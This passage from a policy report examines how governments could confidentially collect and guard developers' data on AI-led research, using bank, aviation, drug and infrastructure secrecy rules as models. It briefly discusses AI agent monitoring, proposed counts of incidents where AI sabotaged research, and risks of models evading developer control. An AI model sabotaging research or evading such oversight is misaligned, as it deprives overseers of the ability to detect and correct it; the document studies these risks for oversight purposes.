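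However, each new custodian increases the number of people with access to the data. Suppose four officials can open the table in Washington, six in London and ten in Brussels, and that each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of losing control of their account. The chance that at least one account is compromised in a given year rises from about 2% with Washington alone to 5% with London and nearly 10% with all three. A thief can also target the least secure of the three systems, and a journalist can request the data under the most permissive public-records law.

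Developers should arrange access to their models and safeguard designs directly with each institute, as they did in the joint tests. Sharing between governments makes most sense for methods, warnings, and results the developer has agreed to release.

Larkmoor could authorise a warning in advance, for example by agreeing that the center may tell one named official in London whenever AI's share of research tasks more than doubles in a quarter. That condition would already have been met twice in 2026, when the share rose from 4% to 10% and then from 10% to 24%. If the agreement also required the share to be above 20%, only the second rise, in the third quarter, would have qualified.

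## How other regulators keep companies' secrets

Larkmoor's advance permission to warn one official in London would be an unusual clause in an AI testing agreement, but bank examiners, aviation authorities and medicines agencies have held companies' secrets for decades and settled similar questions long ago. The US government also collects secrets about critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. The rules in all these fields are public, so anyone drafting a statute or contract for an AI institute can copy them.

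| Regime | Do companies have to submit data? | Main law | Longest usual prison sentence for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Yes | Banking statutes and the Federal Reserve's rules | One year for officials; ten if prosecutors treat the leak as theft of government property |
| UK financial supervision | Mostly | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 348 | Two years |
| US aviation safety data | No | 49 U.S.C. 40123 | No penalty of its own; one year for federal employees under the Trade Secrets Act |
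| US medicines approval | Yes, to sell a drug | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 301(j) | One year for a first offence |
| US critical infrastructure programme | No | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | One year, plus dismissal |

### Bank supervision

US banks must admit examiners, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, calls what it learns about the banks it supervises "confidential supervisory information". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), this covers examination reports, supervisors' letters and anything derived from them. The Fed treats all of it as its own property, including copies in a bank's files.

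The secrecy rules bind the bank as well as its supervisors. With very limited exceptions, a bank may not disclose the rating its supervisors give it, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*. It may show this confidential information to its own staff, lawyers and auditors. Other contractors must sign a secrecy agreement, and the bank must keep a record of what it showed them.

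The Fed can give the information to other bank supervisors without waiting for a request. Any other agency, including law enforcement, must write to the Fed's general counsel to identify the information, explain why the agency cannot get it from the bank or elsewhere, state the legal purpose and promise not to pass the information on. If the American center had such a rule, a federal purchasing office that wanted Larkmoor's table would have to explain in writing why it could not get the table from Larkmoor. The weakness for the bank is that the general counsel can approve a request without telling the bank.

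In 2014 Rohit Bansal, who had left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague still working there. Both men pleaded guilty to a minor charge of stealing government property and received probation and small fines. Goldman paid fines of $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Fed. The fines on Goldman are the useful precedent for a developer worried that a tester will take its confidential data to a rival, because a company that expects to pay millions has a reason to check what its recruits bring with them.

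In Britain, section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* covers information about anyone's business that the financial regulators receive for their work, whether or not they compelled anyone to supply it. To disclose it, they need the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it concerns. The duty also binds former employees, contractors, outside experts and anyone who obtains the information from them, even indirectly.

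Requiring two consents would close a gap in sharing between allies. If the same rule covered the AI Security Institute and the American center had sent it Larkmoor's table, the institute would need consent from both the center and Larkmoor before forwarding the table to Brussels.

Separate regulations set out exceptions to the ban. Better Regulation's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001* (2001) lists provisions for disclosure to other authorities and in criminal proceedings, and limits on how recipients may use the information. Section 348 also simplifies the regulators' position under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Because a statute forbids disclosure, the information is absolutely exempt, and the regulator does not have to weigh the public interest.

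Bank regulators do publish some information. The Fed publishes its final enforcement orders and the annual stress test results for each of the largest banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) publishes the number and combined assets of the banks it considers in trouble, but not their names.

### Aviation safety data

Airlines record far more flight data than the law requires them to report, and the US government wants to see the rest. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* (1996) lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promise secrecy if its head finds that disclosure would discourage companies from volunteering such data and that the data help with safety. Neither the FAA nor any agency that receives the data from it may then disclose them. In 2024 Congress extended the ban to private recipients.

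*Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how the FAA protects data that companies give it voluntarily. The FAA normally publishes an order naming the programme and the kind of data it protects, then refuses public-records requests for that data. If it receives a subpoena, it contacts the company and releases the data only if both agree or a court orders it to.

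Another agency can get the data only if it explains its safety or security need in writing and promises to limit access to people who share that need. The regulations do not count Congress as an agency, so giving the data to a committee would count as a disclosure. A committee that had subpoenaed the data would probably dispute that reading.

The FAA may disclose the data to correct a continuing danger or to help a criminal investigation. It may also publish summaries that do not identify the source. If it ends a programme, the data it has already received remain protected, unlike data under H.R. 9363, the American bill whose secrecy rules would expire after five years. In an emergency, a company can ask for protection orally and the FAA can grant it without public consultation, normally for up to 60 days.

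These rules restrict disclosure. Separate rules govern whether the FAA may punish an airline for what its data show. One of them bars the FAA from using data from approved flight-recorder programmes in enforcement cases, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

#### Pooling the data

In 2007 the FAA and the industry began pooling such data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. According to the programme's website, each airline owns the data it submits, no other participant can see it directly, and nobody may use it to punish anyone. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data and removes identifying details.

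In return, an airline can compare its own record with the average of the others. By September 2020 the programme covered 41 airlines and 99% of airline operations, according to *OIG*, Homeland Security Today's summary of a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The FAA has since extended protection to information shared through the wider government-industry team that now oversees such work, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The protection can last indefinitely, but the order excludes information about crime, falsification and recklessness. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) had also proposed excluding information that shows a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility." Such a broad exclusion would worry Larkmoor, because an official could decide that a table omitting 500 routine jobs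 was careless and therefore unprotected.

#### Who does not get the data

The secrecy that keeps the airlines' trust also keeps information from other people with safety duties. The inspector general found that the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors the programme's national trend data. AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About* reports that Todd Hauptli, who heads an association of airport executives, told senators that others sometimes withhold safety information from airports because airports are subject to public-records laws. Yet airports are often the ones that can fix a confusing sign or retrain their drivers.

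A regulator can also fail to make good use of the data it holds, as the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 showed. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident, which killed 67 people, to failures by the FAA and the Army. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA crash* reports that the board also found that limited access to near-miss data, and limited use of it, had made the danger harder to spot. The board did not blame the secrecy law. The FAA had several chances to identify the risk but analysed its data poorly, and an AI institute with too few analysts could fail in the same way with a file like Larkmoor's.

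### Medicines

A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show the regulator exactly how it makes the medicine. In the United States, section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids anyone to reveal a secret manufacturing method learned this way, except to health officials, to courts in relevant cases and to Congress. Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, it also forbids anyone to use the method for their own advantage. An official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who joined a rival drug company and copied a method would break this law even without telling anyone about it.

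The FDA also has a way to handle secrets that a drug company is not allowed to know. An ingredient supplier can send its manufacturing details directly to the FDA in a "drug master file". The drug company then submits a letter from the supplier permitting the FDA to consult the file. An AI institute could use this method to check Larkmoor's figure of 53 million chip-hours. The company that rents Larkmoor its computers could file its usage records with the institute without showing Larkmoor its other business data.

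A rival drug maker generally cannot apply to sell a copy that relies on the FDA's findings about a new active ingredient until five years after approval. After that, the original developer's test results help cheaper copies reach the market, but its manufacturing methods stay secret.

After approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA has to publish its reviewers' reports within 30 days, with the trade secrets blacked out. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes assessment reports and, in many cases, the clinical studies themselves. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected PTC Therapeutics' challenge to this openness, holding that a company objecting to release must explain how disclosing particular passages would harm it. Broadly, the public learns how well a drug works and how safe it is, but not how to make it. A similar division would suit AI models, because the public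 has a stake in whether a model can write hacking tools, while how it was trained matters mostly to rivals.

The public has learned much less about rejected drugs. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie compared 61 of the agency's rejection letters with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company announced nothing. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this. The FDA began publishing batches of these letters in 2025. An AI institute that leaves developers to announce their own results should expect similar omissions.

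### Critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in 2002 because most American infrastructure is privately owned and its owners were reluctant to tell the government about weak points. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, now runs the programme. A company submits information voluntarily, with a statement asking for protection. If it gives the information orally, it can send the statement within a reasonable period afterwards. This rule would have covered the 24% figure that Larkmoor's head of research mentioned on a call.

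Officials and contractors can see the protected material if they have training, homeland-security duties and a need to know. State and local officials can qualify too, and federal law overrides their public-records laws for this material. Without the company's written consent, neither the government nor anyone else may use information submitted in good faith directly in a civil lawsuit. The government may still use it in criminal cases and give it to Congress.

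The statute also preserves everyone's right to obtain the same facts independently, the safeguard that H.R. 9363 lacks. If a pipeline company reported a faulty valve under the programme, a regulator could not use the report to sue, but its inspectors could still discover the fault themselves. The government may issue public warnings based on the material if it takes care to protect the source and the company's secrets.

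Strong legal protection attracted little data at first. In 2006 Congress's auditors found that the programme had received about 290 submissions in roughly its first two years, and that companies were unsure how the government would use and share what they sent. These companies had less reason to submit than airlines, which get useful comparisons in return for their data.

In its present form, the programme would not protect most of Larkmoor's file. It covers information about the security of critical infrastructure, and a figure for the share of research that AI leads does not clearly qualify. A report on how Larkmoor guards its data centers would be more likely to.

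### The theft from the European Medicines Agency

On 9 December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed a cyber-attack. Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had accessed documents from their submission for a Covid-19 vaccine, and Moderna reported the same about its own a few days later. The EMA traced the breach to a single computer application. The attack did not delay the first vaccine, which the agency recommended on 21 December.

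The worse damage came in January 2021, when some of the stolen documents appeared online, including internal emails from the previous November about the assessment of the vaccines. The agency said that the thieves had altered some of the emails before publishing them, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Proving this in detail would have meant publishing more of the confidential file. There is no public evidence that another manufacturer copied a vaccine from the stolen papers.

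Laws against leaks do little about this kind of attack. If a thief stole Larkmoor's table, changed 24% to 42% and posted it, Larkmoor could deny the figure, but readers would have no reason to believe the denial unless Larkmoor revealed the true figure. To prepare for this, a custodian can compute a digital fingerprint of each file on arrival, adding some random text so that nobody can guess the contents by trial and error, and give the fingerprint to an outside auditor. If a forgery appeared, the auditor could check it against the fingerprint and confirm that it was not the file Larkmoor had sent.

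### The unpublished warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The government guaranteed all its deposits, and the FDIC first estimated the cost at about $20 billion. Seven weeks after the failure, the Fed published a review of its own supervision, along with confidential documents it would normally never release. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Since 2021, examiners had been warning its managers about their plans for a cash shortage.

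Secrecy was at most one cause of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The bank's public accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds, against $16 billion of equity, so investors could see the biggest danger. They could not see that examiners had kept finding problems that managers had not fixed. In its review, the Fed also blamed supervisors for acting too slowly on what they knew.

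Publishing the findings in 2022 might have forced the managers to act, but it might also have started the run earlier, which is the usual argument for keeping bank ratings secret. This argument is weaker for frontier AI developers, which have no depositors, but publishing findings about them could also cause harm. If an institute announced that AI led 24% of Larkmoor's research, the company's rivals might automate their own research faster to keep up.

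An institute that cannot publish a warning needs another way to make sure someone acts on it. It could promise, for example, to send any serious finding still open after 90 days to a named minister and a legislative committee. A fixed trigger also needs a good measure of the problem. US law requires supervisors to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above them until it failed.

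### Hiding five companies in one total

The aviation programme can publish averages because dozens of airlines take part. Suppose an institute asks Larkmoor and four invented rivals how many chip-hours they use for automated research, and publishes only the total.

| Company | Chip-hours, July to September 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Larkmoor | 53 |
| Company B | 40 |
| Company C | 20 |
| Company D | 8 |
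| Company E | 4 |
| Total | 125 |

Company B subtracts its own 40 million from the total and learns that the other four used 85 million between them. From this alone, it knows only that Larkmoor used at most 85 million. But data centers are hard to hide, and B may be able to estimate from leases and power contracts that C, D and E together used between 25 and 40 million, which would put Larkmoor between 45 and 60 million. Publishing the average of 25 million instead of the total would make no difference, since B can multiply it by five.

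Revisions are even more dangerous. If Larkmoor reported late, the institute might publish a total of 72 million for four companies and correct it to 125 million a week later. Anyone who knew which company had been late, not only a rival, could then subtract the first total from the second to get Larkmoor's exact figure of 53 million.

The institute would reveal less by publishing vaguer figures. If it published only that the total was between 100 and 150 million, B's estimate for Larkmoor would widen to between 20 and 85 million. If it published only that two of the five companies had passed 30 million, B would know that it was one of them and would probably guess that Larkmoor was the other, but would not learn how far past 30 million Larkmoor was. A precise total would probably expose the largest developers, but not every aggregate would expose every developer.

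Combined figures can reveal a company's identity even when they cover many companies. In the first quarter of 2018, the number of banks on the FDIC's problem list fell from 95 to 92, while their combined assets rose from $13.9 billion to $56.4 billion. A large bank had plainly joined the list. Newspapers soon reported that it was Deutsche Bank's American subsidiary, which had assets of about $42 billion.

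Section 348 exempts a summary if nobody can ascertain information about a particular person "from it". B's lawyers could argue that B also used its own figure, so the summary alone revealed nothing. The Fed's rule on the data it collects through standard forms allows aggregates only if no company's data are "derivable", which better covers what B did. An AI institute should copy that word and, before publishing a total, work out what each contributor could learn from it.

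### What an AI institute could copy

Several features would transfer with little change:

- Former staff and contractors commit an offence if they leak, as under section 348, and a rival that uses the leaked data pays a large fine, as Goldman did.
- Nobody may use a secret for personal advantage, as well as reveal it, as in the American medicines law.
- An agency that wants the data must state its need in writing and explain why it cannot ask the company, as the Fed requires.
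- The duty of secrecy follows the data to every later recipient and outlasts the programme, as in aviation.
- Regulators and litigants may not use volunteered data directly, but may obtain the same facts independently, as in the infrastructure programme.
- The institute can warn the public about an uncorrected danger while hiding the source.

The institutes could already adopt the written request by contract and arrange for suppliers to file their records directly, but the criminal offences and the limits on regulators need legislation. In Britain, a short act applying something like section 348 to the AI Security Institute would also give the institute's own test results an absolute exemption from public-records requests, which they now lack.

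AI safety institutes should not adopt the rule that bars banks from disclosing their own ratings. A developer should be free to publish an institute's findings about its model. The institute should be able to correct a misleading account, because drug companies have given such accounts when regulators rejected their products.

The reason to submit data is harder to transfer. Banks and drug makers submit confidential data because they cannot operate without permission. Neither the American center nor the British institute can grant or refuse such permission, and the AI Office can fine a developer but does not license models before sale. The aviation programme seems closer because it is voluntary, but airlines take part partly to compare themselves with competitors. With only five developers, a useful comparison would reveal too much. The most the institute could safely offer Larkmoor might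 be a private answer to one question each year, such as whether the share of its research led by AI was above or below the median of the five. Larkmoor would learn that at least two rivals were behind it, or at least two ahead, which may not be enough to persuade its lawyers to let it submit.

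## Whether the institutes' mandates suit monitoring AI self-acceleration

Suppose Larkmoor's lawyers agreed to submit the quarterly file. An official would still need a reason to open it and the authority to ask about the jump from 10% to 24%. Monitoring AI self-acceleration requires four things of a custodian:

- regular figures from inside every leading developer, because one company's numbers cannot show whether the whole industry is speeding up;
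- the power to check those figures against work logs and computing bills;
- staff who can interpret them;
- a duty to look, since a small office will otherwise spend its time on the tasks it has to do.

The institutes have far more experience of testing models, which answers a different question.

### What a test of a finished model misses

Tests can show that a model is able to do research, but not how much research its developer uses it for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score 15 months later. Anthropic concluded that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. This conclusion is easier to believe because it obliges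 Anthropic to disclose more about itself.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most such benchmarks cover software engineering. Researchers also have to choose which ideas to pursue, often with unclear goals and slow feedback. A rising score can therefore show that automation is getting closer without showing how close it is.

Testing before release also comes late. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research with no outward sign. Suppose Larkmoor started using a model for its research in April and sent it to an institute for testing in September, before an October launch. The model would have had five months to help build its successor before the institute could test it.

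The largest gap concerns feedback, in which better AI does more research and so produces better AI. New ideas also get harder to find, and researchers summarise the balance between these two effects in a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Suppose AI did all of a company's research, and each doubling of the total research done so far let the same chips run 2^r times as many AI researchers. If r were 1.2, that workforce would grow 2.3 times with each doubling, and the next doubling would take about 13% less time than the one before. If r were 0.8, the workforce would grow only 1.7 times, and the next doubling would take about 15% longer.

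Chan and Winter's 20 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI would progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way. They warn that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent such a speed-up.

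A better estimate of r requires knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. Larkmoor's file contains only the last of these, and testing its models would not reveal the other two.

### The figures developers publish

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In September 2026 it proposed measuring how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of each.

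Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development using a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 in 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and AL5 in none of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, including Slack messages.

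Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in the method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Companies have no standard way to make such measurements, and Anthropic used AI to rate AI's work. If the rating model tended to exaggerate Claude's contribution, the index would rise with no change in the research.

Careful readers also interpret the 26% differently. Chan and colleagues, whose paper has an Anthropic co-founder among its authors, describe it as work that AI "autonomously completed" under high-level supervision, which is a stronger claim than saying AI did most of a task. They also date the starting figure to March instead of February. Specialists can disagree about what a published index means, so an official could easily misread a confidential one.

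Larkmoor's 24% is similarly ambiguous because it is a share of tasks, regardless of their length. If the 240 tasks that AI led would each have taken a researcher five hours, and the other 760 would have taken 20 hours each, the AI-led tasks would represent 1,200 of 16,400 hours, or about 7% of the work. A rival that measured hours would look far less automated than Larkmoor even if the two companies worked in the same way.

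Anthropic's oversight figures also raise the question of who checks its monitoring systems. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor examined every action before it was carried out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, which implies at least 21,000 blocked actions that month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. To know whether 50 was enough, an outsider would need to see the transcripts that were not escalated.

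OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that handles well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic's number measures how much of its work AI leads, while OpenAI's claim is about how demanding a task its AI can complete. A company could have such an intern and use it for only 5% of its research, so readers cannot tell from the two announcements which company is further ahead.

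Neither company had an independent check when it published, but Anthropic has since allowed one. On 5 November METR, which has staff inside the company, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

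The redactions support developers' claim that acceleration data are unusually sensitive, but they also leave the best evidence about Anthropic's research with Anthropic and METR. Even with that evidence, METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it. A government analyst with only a table of nine numbers would have much less evidence.

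### Proposals for common measures

In March, before either company published its figures, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 standard metrics and rated how sensitive each one is. They recommended that governments develop confidential reporting systems for four:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run;
- incidents in which AI tried to subvert the company's research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment;
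- how the company divides its computing power among research activities;
- the capital share, meaning spending on computing power as a percentage of all spending on AI research.

They rated the first as highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's strategy. To limit this exposure, they suggested reporting industry-wide totals, but with only five developers, a total can reveal a lot about the largest.

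These metrics are more useful together. Suppose Larkmoor spent $200 million on researchers in both the first and third quarters, while its spending on computing rose from $600 million to $1 billion. Its capital share would rise from 75% to 83%. This might mean that AI was taking over research, or only that Larkmoor had started a large training run. A breakdown of how Larkmoor used its computing power would help to distinguish the two, since automated research uses chips to run existing models and training uses them to build a new one.

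A company that monitors its agents closely will find more subversion incidents than one that hardly looks, so a custodian that compared the counts might blame the more careful company. To use the counts, the custodian would need to know how each company searches for incidents, and those details are sensitive too.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests further measures, such as how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often the agents make mistakes and which problems staff give them. It recommends that developers combine many such signals in statistical models, have analysts adjust the results, and design summaries that they could share securely with regulators. It does not specify how much detail the summaries should contain.

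*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) replied sceptically in October. It describes the 14 metrics as indirect signs that lag behind events, and questions what value would show that the risk had become excessive. The March proposal gives no such value. This is a serious problem for any law that would force a company to stop at a certain level of automation, but less serious for a custodian that has to ask questions, because the custodian can act on a change of pace. If AI's share of research more than doubles in a quarter, the custodian has a good reason to telephone Larkmoor, even if nobody can say whether 24% is dangerous.

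*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need reports well before such a threshold. It proposes legally requiring developers to report their AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with particular attention to automated research, so that governments can decide on restraint before systems can automate that research. Voluntary figures like Anthropic's would not be enough, because a company could stop publishing them once they became alarming.

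### What the mandates cover

The American center's instructions do not forbid it to study self-acceleration, but they emphasize other risks. The Commerce Department's June 2025 statement directed it to evaluate "AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security", concentrating on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and chemical weapons. The phrase "such as" allows for other dangers, but the word "demonstrable" makes self-acceleration hard to include, because nobody could demonstrate harm from a rising share of AI-led research until late in the process.

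The center must also assess "the state of international AI competition", which would give officials grounds to ask for Larkmoor's figures. But someone reading them to learn whether the United States was ahead might see the third-quarter numbers as good news.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a similar emphasis. It has the center lead evaluations of frontier systems for national-security risks, together with agencies expert in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. The plan does not name automated AI research among those risks.

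Biden gave the clearest American instruction on the subject in his national security memorandum of October 2024. He told the institute to test at least two unreleased models within 180 days, including for the ability to "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". The capabilities in question were dangerous ones such as hacking. The institute's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that autumn included AI-development tasks.

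It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. Its deadline passed in April 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI and told officials to review the actions taken under it. No formal repeal of the memorandum itself seems to be public. Even if it is still in force, it called for only one round of model tests, which would not have produced a file like Larkmoor's.

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in June 2026, is narrower because its benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". It also ties the government's access to a planned release, so it would not give officials access to a system that Larkmoor kept for its own research.

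The Super Intelligence Force that Trump created in October could widen the government's interest. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Congress has come closer to addressing self-acceleration. If H.R. 9363 passes, its amendment on trends in autonomous AI research would explicitly require the center to examine those trends.

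The British government's founding paper for its institute, published in November 2023, described evaluations that might track "the ability to leverage AI systems to create more powerful systems". The institute's research agenda still includes autonomous systems and the risk of people losing control of them. Its memorandum with Google DeepMind goes beyond testing and provides for sharing information on accelerating progress. None of these documents obliges the institute to collect figures regularly or any company to supply them. The institute is allowed to study self-acceleration, but a minister could drop the subject without asking Parliament.

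EU law comes closest to a duty to monitor AI self-acceleration. One of the AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, lists "training other models" as a source of systemic risk from general-purpose AI. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. It lists the ability to "automate AI research and development" among the model capabilities that can create systemic risk. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, and must report on their assessments to the AI Office.

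The code does not prescribe a measure of automated research, so Larkmoor might meet its obligations with a short written description and no percentages. Chan and colleagues list the code, and laws in California and New York, among the reporting rules that either cover internal research use inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report. The AI Office could still demand the percentages under Article 91 for a model sold in Europe. It has used that power to ask about security and copyright, but there is no public sign that it has asked how much research is done by AI.

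### Evaluators, auditors and a state office

Outside evaluators invited by companies have the most suitable instructions for monitoring AI self-acceleration. Anthropic has promised to embed people from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They are to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as its index of AI-led research. The news agency ANI reported in September that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the first substantial result.

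Embedded evaluators meet three of the four requirements for monitoring self-acceleration. They have data from inside the company, a means of checking it and people who understand it. The fourth requirement is a duty to look, and theirs depends on the company, which chooses them, agrees their terms and can end the arrangement. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require the most capable developers to accept embedded auditors, and compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing inspectors at power plants. The auditors could be private or government bodies.

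The auditors under the White House accord will have a different job. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to controls in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to preventing its models from hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work and report to a committee of independent board members. The list of risks is almost the same as the Commerce Department's.

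In December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

An auditor working to these terms would ask whether Larkmoor's monitor stops an agent from breaking into another company's computers, but would have no particular reason to ask what share of research the agent does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing, so two companies' audits may be impossible to compare, even on the risks it lists. A company could add self-acceleration to its own auditor's instructions, and it would make sense to send the results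 to the board committee.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires reports from developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The act exempts the summaries from the state's public-records law.

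This is the only reporting duty discussed here that directly targets internal use. Its weakness is the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading its developer's control, but not faster research. Larkmoor could honestly report that it saw no such risk without mentioning the 24%. The office may pass what it receives to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, though it must consider trade secrets when it does.

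### How the holders compare

The table scores each holder of acceleration data from 0 to 2 on the five tests of a custodian. A 0 means the holder mostly fails the test, a 1 means it partly passes and a 2 means it mostly passes. The scores are judgements based on the public record in December 2026. The scores for the accord's auditors are provisional because some companies may not have hired theirs yet.

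| Holder | Keeps the data secret | Keeps to the agreed purpose | Understands the data | Is free to act | Will last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American center | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| British institute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Embedded evaluators, on METR's terms at Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Auditors and board committees under the accord | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
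| California's Office of Emergency Services | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The embedded evaluators are the best at protecting secrecy because they use the company's own hardware, so the company does not have to trust another organisation's computers. All three government bodies are legally bound to secrecy, but none has published a security standard for its files, and hackers broke into the Commission's systems twice in 2026. California's reports are clearly exempt from public records requests, but the exemption does not protect them from theft.

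The AI Office scores well on purpose limitation because it must state the purpose of each request and court rulings restrict reuse. The embedded evaluators and the auditors work for a purpose set by contract and do not share an organization with a regulator. British law limits reuse but lets the intelligence agencies receive the data. California's office can forward a report to several other bodies. The American center scores lowest because almost nothing in the law stops other federal officials from using its files, and some of the center's own officials now report informally to a White House office.

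Few organisations can interpret acceleration data well. METR and the British institute both employ people who have studied AI agents in detail. The American center has such people too, but probably only a handful. Part of the AI Office's staff works on safety, but the office has had little time to learn from the companies. California's emergency managers have no obvious reason to know how a laboratory counts research tasks, although they could hire someone who does. Auditors' expertise will vary, and the accord does not set a qualification for them.

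Which body is freest to act depends on the action needed. The AI Office can warn governments and fine companies. METR can publish its conclusions and complain about redactions, but cannot make a company wait. The British institute can warn ministers and has published embarrassing findings, though companies decide what it sees. The American center can reach the White House quickly, but has published no evaluation of an American developer's model since June. California's office can alert other authorities, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from companies that do not report. The accord's auditors report to the company's board.

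Only the AI Office's position seems secure, because its powers come from a statute that the Commission cannot change alone. The British institute has no statute, though it has survived changes of government. California's office has one, but Congress might override it. The American center has lost two directors in a year. A company can dismiss its evaluators or leave the accord at any time.

Adding up the scores would be misleading. The embedded evaluators would have a higher total than either national institute, but their high marks for secrecy and understanding would not matter once a company had dismissed them.

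### The case for a government institute, and the case against

Government institutes can see several companies and do not need their business. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has some reason to soften its criticism. The public version of METR's assessment gave its conclusions about risk without most of the evidence for them. Redactions meant to keep secrets from rivals need not apply to an official who is bound to keep those secrets, so an official could read the full version and tell a minister whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions.

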